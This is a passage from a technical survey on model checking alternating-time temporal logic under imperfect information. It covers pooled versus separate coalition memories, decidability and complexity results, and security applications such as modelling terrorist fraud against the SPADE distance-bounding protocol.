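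An algorithm needs a finite summary of which histories a strategy must treat alike. When members pool their observations, the coalition's information set provides one. When they keep separate memories, histories can be linked in a chain, with each link joining two histories that one of the members cannot tell apart. A chain is harder to summarise because a new observation can break a link in the middle, and the two ends then stay connected only if other histories bridge the gap. An information set does not record whether they do, and there is no limit on the length of the chain. If both members observe nothing, they have the same view and the algorithm can treat them as one player, so having little information is not a problem in itself.

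### Earlier results on teams and distributed programs

The basic result is older than ATL. In *Multiple-person alternation*, Peterson and Reif (1979) extended Turing machines to model games between teams whose members have incomplete information. Reif and Peterson later summarised one consequence of this work, that there is a three-player game which needs only constant space but whose outcome is undecidable. Since the game has finitely many positions, the difficulty comes from what the players can remember about how they reached them.

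*Cooperating in Video Games?* (Coulombe and Lynch, 2018) describes a particularly simple game of this kind. Two team members and one opponent enter bits into a finite automaton. In each round, the opponent sees the automaton's state and enters two bits. One team member sees only the first bit and the other sees only the second, and each enters one bit in reply. The team wins if the automaton reaches a winning state. No algorithm can decide for every such automaton whether the team can force a win. Coulombe and Lynch use this result to prove that the same question is undecidable for idealised versions of several video games, including Team Fortress 2 and Mario Kart.

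Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, studied the problem as one of software design. A designer specifies in temporal logic what several connected processors should do together, and wants finite-state programs, one per processor, that together meet the specification whatever inputs arrive. The processors correspond to the members of a coalition, and their environment to the opponent. Synthesis from LTL specifications is undecidable even for two processors, if each receives its own input from the environment and they do not communicate.

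Finkbeiner and Schewe, in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis*, give a new proof that resembles Vester's game. Each of two processes must output the successive configurations of a Turing machine when it receives a start command. If both processes begin a configuration at the same time and one process's configuration follows the other's, the specification requires their next configurations to be related in the same way. Neither process knows when the other started, so each has to output the machine's actual computation. The specification also requires both processes to reach the halting state, so finite-state programs exist exactly when the machine halts.

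The problem remains undecidable even if the processes can read each other's output. Finkbeiner and Schewe add a secret key to each process's input and apply the specification to the decrypted output, so what one process reads from the other is meaningless without the key. But the problem becomes decidable if one of the two processes also receives everything the environment sends to the other. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (*Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, 2018) likewise prove decidability for ATL\* when the agents' observations form a hierarchy.

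## How model checking works when the coalition pools its information

A coalition that pools its observations acts like one player who sees part of the system. It has a single indistinguishability relation, so the chains of histories that algorithms for separate memories cannot handle do not arise. Its information set S, the set of states it considers possible, contains everything about the past that still matters. If two histories lead to the same S, any plan that works after one also works after the other. A finite system has finitely many information sets, so an algorithm can check each of them. Dima and colleagues base their algorithm for ATL_iR^D on this fact.

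### The labelling loop

The algorithm works from the inside of the formula outwards:

1. Take an innermost subformula, in which one operator applies only to propositions.
2. If the operator belongs to a coalition A, split every state q into pairs (q, S), where S is an information set of A that contains q.
3. Decide for each pair whether the subformula is true there, and label the pairs where it is with a fresh proposition.
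4. Put the fresh proposition in place of the subformula and repeat with the new system.

Formulas combined with "and" or "not" do not require a split. At the end, the whole formula has been reduced to one proposition, and the original formula is true in the system exactly when every initial state is labelled with that proposition.

Dima and colleagues prove that splitting does not change the truth value of any formula of the logic. A pair (q, S) has the same propositions as q, each run of the old system corresponds to exactly one run of the new one, and the coalitions have the same strategies in both. The fresh propositions are invisible to all agents, since otherwise the others could learn something about a coalition's information from a label about what that coalition can do.

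Step 3 tests D_A p in the usual way, by checking that p is true in every state in S. For "next", ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p is true at (q, S) if A has one joint action that leads from every state in S only to states where p is true, whatever the other agents do.

In the carriage example, suppose robot 1 has perfect recall, knows that the carriage starts at position 0, and wants to keep it away from position 1 for one step. Five pairs can occur.

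| Pairs | Next states if robot 1 waits | Next states if robot 1 pushes | ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X ¬pos1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (q0, {q0}) | q0, q2 | q0, q1 | true |
| (q1, {q1}) | q0, q1 | q1, q2 | false |
| (q2, {q2}) | q1, q2 | q0, q2 | true |
| (q0, {q0, q2}) and (q2, {q0, q2}) | q0, q1, q2 | q0, q1, q2 | false |

The carriage is at position 0 in both (q0, {q0}) and (q0, {q0, q2}), but the formula is true only in the first. No labelling of the three original states could therefore be correct, so the algorithm has to split the states before labelling them.

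These tests depend only on the information set S, so two pairs with the same S always get the same label for a formula that begins with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ or D_A.

### Keeping track of an unseen goal

"Until" is harder because the coalition may not notice when it has reached its goal, so the information set alone is not enough.

For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ p₁ U p₂, Dima and colleagues therefore use pairs of sets (R1, R2). R2 is the coalition's information set. R1 contains the states in R2 that can be reached by some history that fits the coalition's observations and has not yet reached the goal p₂.

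These pairs are the states of a tree automaton, a finite machine that accepts or rejects infinite trees. Each tree represents a strategy. A node carries the coalition's next joint action, and one branch leaves the node for each observation that could follow. The coalition has a successful strategy exactly when the automaton accepts at least one tree. For a pair (q, S) of the split system, the automaton works as follows:

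- **Start.** If p₁ and p₂ are both false in some state in S, the automaton starts in a failure state. Otherwise R2 is S, and R1 contains the states in S where p₂ is false.
- **Failure.** Suppose the coalition chooses the joint action c. If c can lead from a state in R1 to a state where p₁ and p₂ are both false, the automaton enters the failure state and stays there.
- **Step.** If c cannot lead to failure, there is one new pair for each observation the coalition might make next. The new R2 contains all states that c can reach from R2 and that match the observation. The new R1 contains the states that c can reach from the old R1 and that match the observation, except those where p₂ is true.
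- **Acceptance.** Every branch must reach a pair in which R1 is empty.

Once R1 is empty, it stays empty, because an empty set of states has no successors. From then on, the coalition can take any action.

The bell example shows why the second set is necessary. The bell rings exactly once, at step 0 or step 1, and agent a cannot hear it. The system has three states, "waiting", "ringing" and "silent", and starts in one of the first two. The goal is F ringing, which means "true until ringing".

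| Where the formula is evaluated | Step | R2 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 0 | {waiting, ringing} | {waiting} |
| | 1 | {ringing, silent} | ∅ |
| Step 1 | 1 | {ringing, silent} | {silent} |
| | 2 and later | {silent} | {silent} |

If the formula is evaluated at step 0, the automaton accepts. R1 is empty at step 1, although the agent still doesn't know whether the bell is ringing or has already stopped. If the formula is evaluated at step 1 instead, the automaton rejects because the bell must still ring for the "silent" state to satisfy the formula, and it never rings again. The information set at step 1 is the same in both cases, and only R1 differs.

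*Weak until*, written p₁ W p₂, is also satisfied if p₁ stays true forever and p₂ never becomes true. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p is the special case ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p W false). The automaton has the same states and steps, but a branch no longer has to reach an empty R1. It only has to avoid the failure state. (The acceptance condition printed in the paper would let through branches that fail, but the explanation beside it rules them out.)

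In the carriage example, the automaton for ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G ¬pos1 starts from (q0, {q0}) and fails at once if robot 1 pushes. If robot 1 waits, both sets become {q0, q2}, and then either action leads to failure. The automaton therefore accepts no tree, which confirms that robot 1 cannot keep the carriage away from position 1.

### Searching for a strategy

Dima and colleagues rely on a standard theorem that an algorithm can decide whether an automaton of this kind accepts at least one tree. The automata here are simple enough for a more direct method, a backward search. For "until", the search starts with all pairs in which R1 is empty and repeatedly adds each pair from which some joint action leads only to pairs already included. The coalition has a strategy if the search reaches the starting pair. For "weak until", the search starts with all pairs and repeatedly removes those from which every joint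 action might lead to failure or to a pair already removed. ATL model checking under perfect information uses the same search, on states instead of pairs of sets.

The search also yields the strategy, which consists of one working joint action for each pair in the final collection. For "until", this should be the action that caused the search to add the pair, since another might keep the coalition in a loop. The coalition's controller then needs to store only the current pair and update it after each observation.

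A coalition that pools its information needs only limited memory for ATL goals. A system with n states has at most 3ⁿ pairs, or 59,049 for ten states, because each state is in R1, only in R2, or in neither. Vester's game shows that coalitions with separate memories have no such limit.

### The strategy for Alice and Bob

In the Alice and Bob example, Dima and colleagues check ⟨⟨Alice, Bob⟩⟩F(c ∧ s), which means that the two can get the child fetched and the shopping done. The loop first gives c ∧ s its own label, then splits the states for the coalition {Alice, Bob}.

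The day starts in state q0. When Alice and Bob arrive at work, the system moves to q1, q2 or q3, depending on who gets which task. Nothing they observe reveals the assignment yet, so even together they cannot tell these states apart. The split turns these states into (q1, {q1, q2, q3}), (q2, {q1, q2, q3}) and (q3, {q1, q2, q3}). Every other state q becomes (q, {q}), because Alice and Bob's joint record always identifies it.

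The automaton accepts a tree that contains the following plan.

| Stage | R1 | R2 | What the supervisor tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | {q0} | {q0} | both go to work |
| Tasks assigned | {q1, q2, q3} | {q1, q2, q3} | both start working |
| Tasks now observable | one state | the same state | anyone with the long task finishes it, then one shops and the other fetches the child |
| Both errands done | ∅ | {q12} | anything |

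From the third stage onwards, the tree has one branch for each assignment. If one agent has the long task, the other idles and later does the shopping. If both have the short task, either can do the shopping. Every branch reaches (∅, {q12}), where both errands are done, and none reaches the failure state.

The plan has to prescribe the same joint action in q1, q2 and q3. It can still work, because all three assignments require both Alice and Bob to start working, and the supervisor does not have to divide the errands until it knows the assignment. If Alice and Bob had to commit to errands while R2 still contained all three states, no plan would work.

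R1 and R2 are equal here until the last stage. Both agents can see whether the errands are done, so at any moment the goal is outstanding either in every state they consider possible or in none. The example therefore shows the split without the extra bookkeeping that the bell needs.

### Games with one partially informed player

If a goal is visible to the coalition, its task is an ordinary game in which one player has partial information. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) studies a simple form of these games. In each round, player 1 chooses an action, and player 2 chooses the next state from those the action allows. Player 1 sees only an observation, which several states may share.

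The subset construction turns the game into one with perfect information, whose positions are player 1's information sets. Player 1 can guarantee a visible goal in the original game exactly when it can in the new one, but the new game can be exponentially larger. When the input lists all positions, deciding whether player 1 can force the game to reach a visible target is complete for polynomial time under perfect information and EXPTIME-complete under partial information. Chatterjee and colleagues credit the EXPTIME-hardness result to Reif and give a detailed proof.

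The effect of imperfect information on complexity depends on how the input is measured. The related synthesis problem, whose input is a CTL formula without a game graph, is EXPTIME-complete with or without perfect information. Kupferman and Vardi concluded from this that imperfect information adds no complexity. Chatterjee and colleagues reply that the compactness of the formula hides the added complexity, which reappears when the graph is explicit.

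An algorithm can often avoid building every information set. If player 1 can win when its information set is S, it can also win from any non-empty subset of S, because the same strategy has to work in fewer states. The algorithm therefore only needs to store the largest winning sets. These form an *antichain*, a collection of sets in which none contains another, and Chatterjee and colleagues carry out the whole computation on antichains. In the one-step carriage example, the antichain for avoiding position 1 consists of {q0} and {q2}. The method helps in practice, but the worst case remains exponential.

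Partial information changes these games in two other ways. First, neither side may be able to guarantee a win, even when the players take turns. Suppose player 2 secretly picks one of two states that look the same to player 1, who must then pick the matching action. If player 1 picks the wrong one, they play again. Any fixed strategy for player 1 can fail forever, because player 2 might always pick the state that doesn't match player 1's action. But player 2 has no strategy that is certain to stop player 1, since player 1 might guess right.

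Randomness can also help player 1. If it tosses a coin in every round, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, whatever player 2 does. ATL_iR^D allows only strategies without randomness and requires success on every run, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F goal is false in this game. The formula would be true if it required success only with probability 1. Deciding whether a visible target can be reached with probability 1 is also EXPTIME-complete.

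These results show that checking ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p in ATL_iR^D is EXPTIME-complete. The search over pairs (R1, R2) gives the upper bound, since it takes exponential time even if the coalition cannot observe p. The problem is EXPTIME-hard even without pooling, because the hardness proof needs only one agent with perfect recall and imperfect information.

### What nested coalitions cost

A formula may contain one coalition's operator inside another's. For example, K₂⟨⟨1⟩⟩X ¬pos1 means that robot 2 knows that robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 at the next step. The loop first splits the states for robot 1 and labels the pairs, as in the table above. It then splits those pairs for robot 2, so robot 2's new information sets contain pairs such as (q0, {q0}).

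The second split cannot use the original states, for the same reason as with nested knowledge operators. Robot 2 may know that the carriage is at position 0 both when robot 1's information set is {q0} and when it is {q0, q2}, but the formula is true only when the set is {q0}.

As with nested knowledge, each layer can add another exponential, so the running time for k layers is at most a tower of k exponentials.

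Not every operator adds a layer. If ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ appears directly inside another ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, the second split adds nothing, provided the algorithm keeps only pairs that can occur. Operators of different coalitions that stand side by side, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X p, do not need successive splits either, because an algorithm can track both coalitions' information sets in parallel. The loop as Dima and colleagues present it splits again for every coalition operator, which is simpler to prove correct but can waste a lot of space.

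No algorithm can avoid the tower of exponentials, because ATL_iR^D contains CTL with individual knowledge. To express CTL, we add an agent o who observes the exact state and has only one action. Then ⟨⟨o⟩⟩X φ means that φ is true in every possible next state, and "until" and weak until work the same way. With negation, these operators give all of CTL, and D_{a} gives the knowledge of agent a. Bozzelli and colleagues proved that checking such formulas at alternation depth k is hard for (k − 1)-EXPSPACE, so model checking for ATL_iR^D is also nonelementary.

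The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ) means the same as D_Aφ, so coalition operators can express the hard cases even without the operator D. Leaving D out would therefore not make model checking easier.

The published results on the whole logic are less specific about complexity. Dima and colleagues prove that model checking is decidable but state no complexity bound. Model checking is also decidable for the earlier system by Dima and Guelev, who attribute this to the requirement that strategies be uniform with respect to distributed knowledge. Their algorithm rewrites formulas about the past instead of using tree automata. Dima, Enea and Guelev return to tree automata in their 2011 paper. In *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues describe the problem for such "communicating coalitions" as decidable and nonelementary,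 but they cite earlier work for this rather than prove it.

The table puts the bounds together. Depth counts nested operators for the same coalition as one layer.

| Problem | Complexity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a visible target, one partially informed player | EXPTIME-complete | proved by Reif and by Chatterjee and colleagues |
| ATL_iR^D, depth 1 | EXPTIME-complete | search over pairs, and the hardness of such games |
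| ATL_iR^D, depth k ≥ 2 | at least (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-hard, at most a tower of k exponentials in time | hardness of CTL with knowledge, and k rounds of splitting |
| ATL_iR^D, all formulas | decidable, nonelementary | decidability proved by Dima and colleagues, lower bound as for depth k |

A gap remains between the known bounds at depth 2 and above, since more problems may be solvable with a tower of k exponentials in time than with a tower of k − 1 exponentials in memory. But engineers rarely check formulas that nest many coalitions, and for a formula with one or two layers, the size of the system is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the nesting.

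### From ATL to ATL\*

In ATL, each coalition operator comes with a single temporal operator. ATL\* allows any combination of temporal operators, as in ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F G p, which means "A can ensure that p is true forever from some point on". Dima and colleagues wrote in 2010 that they believed their constructions could be generalised to ATL\*, but they did not prove it. No dedicated proof seems to have followed, though one can now derive the result by combining known facts.

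The difficulty is in tracking which histories have reached their goal. With "until", a history can reach its goal at a definite step, and the algorithm can then remove it from R1, but no history achieves F G p at a definite step, because p might still become false later. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that their method does not apply to goals the player cannot observe, and that such games need more involved constructions, which go back to Safra's method for making automata on infinite sequences deterministic.

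However, Bozianu and colleagues cite a result that games between two players remain decidable when one of them has partial information and cannot observe the winning condition. This is enough to replace the (R1, R2) automaton in the loop:

1. Take an innermost subformula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ. After earlier replacements, ψ is an LTL formula about propositions.
2. Split the states for A, as before.
3. For each information set S, solve the game in which the opponent secretly picks a starting state in S and A then tries to make ψ true.
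4. Label the pairs and continue.

The split still preserves the truth of every formula, since it keeps the same runs, observations and strategies. Model checking for the pooled version of ATL\* is therefore decidable. It is 2EXPTIME-hard even without nesting several coalitions' information, because it is the same problem as model checking ATL\* under perfect information when every agent observes the exact state.

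Berthon and colleagues prove that model checking ATL\* is decidable on a class of systems if an algorithm can solve games with goals such as LTL formulas on that class, and if the class still contains each system when play starts from a later position. This theorem alone does not settle whether model checking ATL_iR^D is decidable, because it uses the standard semantics, in which agents forget their observations at each nested coalition operator. An algorithm for ATL_iR^D has to carry the agents' information sets from one layer of nesting to the next.

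## Systems in which separate memories remain manageable

The undecidability proof for separate memories relies on long chains of histories. Each link joins two histories that one member cannot tell apart, though another might. A supervisor removes these chains by giving the coalition a single view. In some systems, the way information reaches the members keeps the chains manageable without a supervisor.

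### When all members learn the same things

*Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2018) defines *A-cast* systems, in which whatever an outsider tells one member of coalition A reaches all members. Formally, if two states look the same to every member and the members take the same actions in both, the two resulting states must look the same to all members or different to all of them.

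The property depends on the coalition. If c can whisper to a but not to b, the system is not {a, b}-cast. It may still be {a, b, c}-cast, because that coalition already has c's information.

The key lemma is about histories that start in the same state and follow the same joint strategy. If a chain of such histories links two of them, no member can tell those two apart. In other words, a link by common knowledge implies a link by distributed knowledge, whereas normally only the converse holds. The proof is by induction on length:

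1. At the start, the histories consist of the same state, so they look the same to everyone.
2. Suppose member a confuses two longer histories. Then a also confused them one step earlier, and by the induction hypothesis so did every other member.
3. The members' strategies are uniform, so each member took the same action in the last step of both histories.
4. The two final states look the same to a, so by the A-cast condition they look the same to every member.
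5. Each link in a chain therefore holds for all members, and so do all the links together.

The same induction shows that members who know their starting state can carry out any pooled plan separately. If they know the plan, each can work out from their own observations everything the coalition needs to know to follow it.

A-cast systems still differ from pooling when members start with private information, because members may have reasons not to share it. In one example, b can show a the value of q, and the goal is X(p ∧ ¬Kₐq). The two agents can achieve this goal only if b keeps the value of q from a.

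To check what a coalition can do, Belardinelli and colleagues start from a general construction that replaces the coalition with a single player. This player chooses actions for all histories in a chain at once. The number of histories can grow at every step, so the game is infinite. The finite version keeps only the first and last state of each history, which gives at most n² pairs for a system with n states. These pairs are enough because linked histories with the same first and last states always receive the same actions. The lemma guarantees this, since no member can tell such histories apart.

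An algorithm can then solve the finite game, label the states with the result and continue with the next coalition operator. Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL\* formulas in which every coalition has the property that the lemma establishes. If the input is a program without whispering outsiders, its list of states can be exponentially larger than the program, which raises the upper bound to 3EXPTIME.

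The definition allows any set of initial states, but the proof of the lemma does not cover every case. The lemma can fail when a chain passes through initial states that some members can tell apart. In the following example, a and b each start with a private clue and then receive a signal.

| History | Clues (a, b) | Signals (a, b) | Who confuses it with the next history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | x, x | a |
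| 2 | 0, 1 | x, y | b |
| 3 | 1, 1 | y, y | a |
| 4 | 1, 0 | y, z | b |
| 5 | 0, 0 | z, z | |

No two different states look the same to both members, and both notice whether the signal after clues (0, 0) is x or z, so the system is {a, b}-cast. Histories 1 and 5 start in the same state and both members can tell them apart, yet a chain links them. If all five histories then lead to one common state, the finite construction wrongly treats histories 1 and 5 as the same.

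This cannot happen if the members know their starting state. It also cannot happen if outsiders always send all members exactly the same signal, as in the programs just mentioned, because every history in a chain then contains the same signals.

### Public actions and broadcast

In many card and board games, the players have secrets at the start but make all their moves openly. Belardinelli and colleagues call actions public if, whenever different joint actions occur in two states that look the same to an agent, the agent can tell the resulting states apart. One way to ensure this is to record the latest joint action in the state and let everyone see it.

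Transitions in these systems are deterministic, so the initial state and the sequence of joint actions determine the whole history. If an agent cannot tell two histories apart, they contain the same actions and can differ only in their initial state. A chain therefore contains at most one history per initial state, however long the game lasts. With 50 possible deals of the cards, no chain has more than 50 histories. For each initial state, the algorithm tracks where the moves so far would have led and whether each agent could by now have ruled that initial state out.

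Model checking is 2EXPTIME-complete for ATL\* with individual, common and distributed knowledge, the same complexity as for ATL\* alone under perfect information. The agents also keep their memories inside nested goals. Nesting does not produce a tower of exponentials, because evaluating what one agent knows about another's knowledge involves the same limited set of histories.

The result covers formulas with overlapping coalitions. For a three-player version of Battleships, one such formula is:

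⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩F⟨⟨1, 3⟩⟩F(lose₂ ∨ ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F win₁)

It means that player 1 can team up first with player 2 and then with player 3, so that either player 2 loses or player 1 can go on to win alone.

Van der Meyden and Wilke studied a related class, *broadcast environments*, in which each agent has a private state that only its own actions can change, and all agents receive the same observations of the environment. Neither class contains the other, because agents in a broadcast environment can act secretly, and in a system with public actions one agent's action can affect another's private state.

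Broadcast environments are A-cast for the coalition of all agents other than the environment. Belardinelli and colleagues argue that systems with public actions are A-cast too, but their argument assumes that two states that look the same will still look the same after the same joint action. A public move can violate this assumption by revealing a hidden card to only one member of the coalition. Systems with public actions are still decidable, because they have finitely many initial states.

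### Agents ordered by what they observe

Another way to control the chains is to require a hierarchy in which, of any two agents, one observes everything the other observes. If a observes everything b observes, any two histories that look the same to a also look the same to b. A chain of links for a and b then reduces to a single link for b.

The algorithm must still account for a's additional information, because agent b needs an action that fits every position a could be in, and a's position includes an information set. The algorithm therefore builds information sets for a and then sets of these sets for b, much as it does for nested knowledge. Each further member with a different view can add an exponential, so model checking is nonelementary.

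Berthon and colleagues prove decidability for all of ATL\* under three versions of this assumption:

- **Hierarchical observation:** the order holds for what the agents see in each state.
- **Static hierarchical information:** the order holds for what they know from their whole record, so an agent may infer what another sees without seeing it directly.
- **Dynamic hierarchical information:** the order can differ from one history to another. For example, two officers may take turns on watch, with each reading the other's log of the last shift before starting their own.

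A still weaker assumption is that a hierarchy exists infinitely often but not all the time. The problem is then known to be decidable only for goals that all agents can observe, and only without nested coalition operators. Nesting is difficult because the labels that replace inner formulas may not be observable.

The nesting order of coalitions matters only in the extension with strategy contexts, where outer strategies stay in force. The truth of an inner formula may then depend on which of infinitely many outer strategies is in force, so the algorithm cannot label states in advance. Berthon and colleagues prove decidability for formulas in which each coalition has a hierarchy and inner coalitions observe at least as much as outer ones. The formula "the server can act so that the client can always get access" qualifies only if the client observes everything the server observes.

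Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, add knowledge operators and let an agent's observations change when its strategy does, for instance when it receives a higher security clearance. They too require observations to become finer deeper inside the formula, and they do not allow a knowledge operator to refer to strategies chosen outside it.

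The second condition concerns whether agents know each other's strategies. Suppose the father in the muddy children puzzle can make false announcements and uses them as a code. In round i, he announces "someone is muddy" if and only if child i is muddy. Children who know the code learn whether they are muddy, but the others learn nothing about themselves, because he might have made the same announcements under another plan.

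Belardinelli and colleagues use this code to argue that the father can make all the children learn their state. But their definition of knowledge covers every possible history, including those in which he follows another plan, so the formula is false under that definition.

Maubert and Murano call knowledge "informed" if it takes the other agents' strategies into account and "uninformed" if it does not. Finding strategies for several agents with goals about knowledge and time is undecidable for informed knowledge, even if the agents form a hierarchy, but decidable for uninformed knowledge with such a hierarchy.

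### Information forks

Similar restrictions apply to the design of distributed programs. An architecture specifies which processes can read which variables. It has an *information fork* if the environment can send information to two processes, directly or through others, without either process seeing what the other receives. The two processors with separate inputs in the undecidability proof for synthesis are a simple example.

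Berthon and colleagues report that synthesis from branching-time specifications is decidable exactly when the architecture has no information forks, and that these cases can be reduced to hierarchical ones. For specifications in alternating-time logics, synthesis is decidable only when the architecture is hierarchical, which is a stricter condition than having no forks.

The following examples compare the conditions for two agents, a and b.

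| What the agents learn | Hierarchy | No information fork | {a, b}-cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment reports only to a | yes | yes | no |
| Each starts with private information, then both receive the same reports | no | no | yes |
| The environment sends each agent separate reports | no | no | no |

The second row has a fork because architectures of this kind have a single initial state, so the environment has to deliver the private information through separate channels.

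### Sending only what is needed

Members can also communicate while keeping some information private. *Strengthening Agents Strategic Ability with Communication* (Huang, Chen and Su, 2016) studies how agents can achieve a goal this way.

In their example, someone tosses two coins. Agent a learns whether both show heads and whether they differ, while agent b sees only the second coin. Each agent then chooses one of two actions, here called "left" and "right". To succeed, both agents must choose left if both coins show tails, right if both show heads, and either action, as long as it is the same one, if the coins differ.

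No plan works without communication. If both coins show tails, b must choose left. Agent b cannot distinguish this from heads–tails, so it also chooses left there, and a must match it. Agent a cannot distinguish heads–tails from tails–heads, so it chooses left there too, and b must match it. But b cannot distinguish tails–heads from two heads, so it also chooses left when both coins show heads, where it should choose right.

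The agents can solve the problem with one message, in which a tells b whether both coins show heads. They then choose right if so and left otherwise. This also satisfies two privacy requirements: b does not learn how the first coin landed when the second shows tails, and a does not learn how either coin landed when the coins differ. Pooling all their information would violate both requirements.

Huang and colleagues add an operator that means "there are messages the agents in G can send each other such that …". Once agents set up a channel, it transmits the same kind of message in every later state, so they add a second operator that can cancel it. In a second round of the coin game, b must never learn how the first coin landed, but the old channel, if left open, would reveal this whenever both coins show heads.

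For agents without memory, model checking is NEXP-complete for systems described by short programs, with or without these operators. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time, even if finding them may take longer. If agents have perfect recall, cancelling a channel does not erase earlier messages, and the general problem is undecidable even for formulas that do not use the operators.

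### Approximating perfect recall

If a system meets none of these conditions, an algorithm can still look for strategies that need only limited memory. If each member is limited to at most k memory values, the algorithm can check every such strategy.

If k memory values are enough for the coalition to achieve its goal, perfect recall is also enough, because a member who remembers everything can follow a strategy that uses less memory. If k values are not enough, a larger number may be, but raising the limit does not always settle the question because some coalitions need unlimited memory. However, Belardinelli and colleagues show that in systems with public actions, finite memory is enough whenever a coalition has a strategy to achieve its goal.

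To prove that a coalition cannot achieve a goal, one can check whether it would fail even if its members pooled their information. If so, it also fails when they keep their information separate. If it would succeed with pooled information, the check is inconclusive, because the strategy may depend on pooling.

The two checks can leave a case undecided. For example, Alice and Bob cannot arrange the shopping and the nursery run without communicating during the day, so the search for a strategy with limited memory fails for every k. But the pooled check succeeds, so neither check proves that they cannot do it.

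These conclusions apply to a single coalition operator whose goal contains no knowledge or coalition operators. Negation reverses the roles of the two checks. For example, to prove that a coalition can bring about a state in which its opponents lack a strategy, we need the limited-memory check for the coalition and the pooled check for its opponents.

The table summarises the restrictions. Unless it says otherwise, agents have synchronous perfect recall and the input lists all states.

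| Assumption | Formulas or problem | Decidable? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-cast for every coalition in the formula, with a known starting state or identical signals | ATL\* | yes | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Public actions | ATL\* with individual, common and distributed knowledge | yes | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Hierarchical observation, or static or dynamic hierarchical information | ATL\* | yes | nonelementary |
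| Hierarchy that recurs infinitely often | ATL\* without nested coalitions, goals visible to all | yes | no bound given |
| Hierarchical observation, with inner coalitions observing at least as much as outer ones | ATL\* with strategy contexts | yes | nonelementary |
| No information forks | synthesis from branching-time specifications | yes | nonelementary |
| No memory, chosen messages, system given as a short program | epistemic ATL with communication operators | yes | NEXP-complete |
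| At most k memory values per member | ATL | yes, but a negative answer says nothing about perfect recall | Δ₂ᵖ-complete for fixed k |

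## Uses in verification, security and team planning

Security protocols often have to withstand an attacker who secretly cooperates with an insider. The two form a coalition with private communication, so coalition operators can describe what the pair can achieve. Belardinelli and colleagues model one such attack with their A-cast systems, in which any message from an outsider reaches all coalition members.

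### An insider who helps an attacker once

In a *distance-bounding* protocol, a prover (such as an ID card) shows a verifier (such as a door lock) who it is and that it is nearby. The verifier sends quick challenges and times the answers. A distant prover cannot answer in time, even through a relay.

In a *terrorist fraud*, a dishonest prover who is far away helps an accomplice near the verifier pass as the prover. The prover could hand over its keys, but the accomplice could then impersonate it forever. The definition therefore counts only help that gives the accomplice no later advantage. A protocol resists the attack if any help sufficient for one success also enables later impersonation, because this deters the prover from helping.

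The case study concerns a protocol called SPADE. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. The prover picks a random session key N and sends it to the verifier, signed and encrypted.
2. The verifier replies openly with two random strings, one of which is called m. Both sides use N and the other string to compute a secret string a.
3. In timed round i, the verifier sends 0 or 1. The correct answer is aᵢ to 0 and aᵢ ⊕ Nᵢ ⊕ mᵢ to 1, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal.

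A distant prover can help by giving the accomplice both answers for every round in advance. Suppose aᵢ = 1, Nᵢ = 0 and mᵢ = 1, so the two answers are 1 and 0. The accomplice can XOR both answers with the public bit mᵢ to get 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0, which is Nᵢ. Repeating this for every round gives the accomplice the whole key.

In SPADE, an accomplice can impersonate the prover in later sessions even if the prover holds back a few answers. This is possible because the protocol has a second mode, in which the verifier sends all of N to anyone who resends the old encrypted message with a string close enough to N.

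The model has three agents, the prover P, the attacker Adv and the verifier V, who go through several sessions. P colludes in one of them by making its key or its list of answers visible to Adv. In words, Belardinelli and colleagues define an attack as a collusion that succeeds once, after which no strategy lets the attacker succeed alone. As a formula, this is:

⟨⟨P, Adv⟩⟩F(helped ∧ ¬⟨⟨Adv⟩⟩F alone)

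Here "helped" means that the verifier has accepted Adv as the distant prover with P's help, and "alone" means that it accepts Adv in a later session without that help. (The formula printed in the paper requires only that Adv has a strategy to *avoid* succeeding alone. That is much weaker, since an attacker can avoid success by not trying.)

The inner coalition operator is necessary because the second condition is about what Adv could do. An attacker who has learned the key could impersonate the prover even if it never uses the key. Earlier verification methods could only approximate terrorist fraud, by specifying the order of events.

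As in the shell game, the inner operator starts a new history, so Adv keeps what it has learned only if the current state records it. In the model, Adv copies the key into its own variable, so it keeps the key.

Belardinelli and colleagues argue that the attacker needs perfect recall because it can delay messages and interleave sessions, so no fixed limit on its memory is safe to assume. They concede that a memoryless semantics would also work for this model if the modeller wrote the attacker's memory into the states.

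The case study shows that terrorist fraud can be expressed in ATL and that the model belongs to a class for which model checking is decidable. It does not verify SPADE. The model has not been implemented, and the paper reports no run of a model checker on it. The model also simplifies the cryptography heavily and replaces distance and timing with a variable for whether the prover is far away.

### Strategies as extra agents

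What an attacker can infer may depend on whether it knows someone else's strategy. In *A Temporal Logic of Strategic Knowledge*, Huang and van der Meyden (2014) record each agent's strategy in the state of the system and introduce an extra "agent" σ(i), whose only information is agent i's strategy. This agent never acts, but it can belong to a group whose information is pooled, so the logic needs no new knowledge operator.

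The system contains the runs of every joint strategy under consideration. D_{i, σ(j)}φ then means that φ is true wherever i's observation and j's strategy are the same as now, so i would know φ if someone told it j's strategy. For example, suppose the father of the muddy children uses his announcements as a code. A child i who hears the signal for "you are muddy" does not know that it is muddy, but D_{i, σ(father)}muddyᵢ is true.

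Huang and van der Meyden apply this to online payments. A payment processor should erase a customer's card number after a transaction, so that nobody who later breaks into the processor can find it. The processor overwrites the number with a random one, but only after the merchant has acknowledged the payment. If the merchant takes too long, the processor still tells the customer that the transaction is done.

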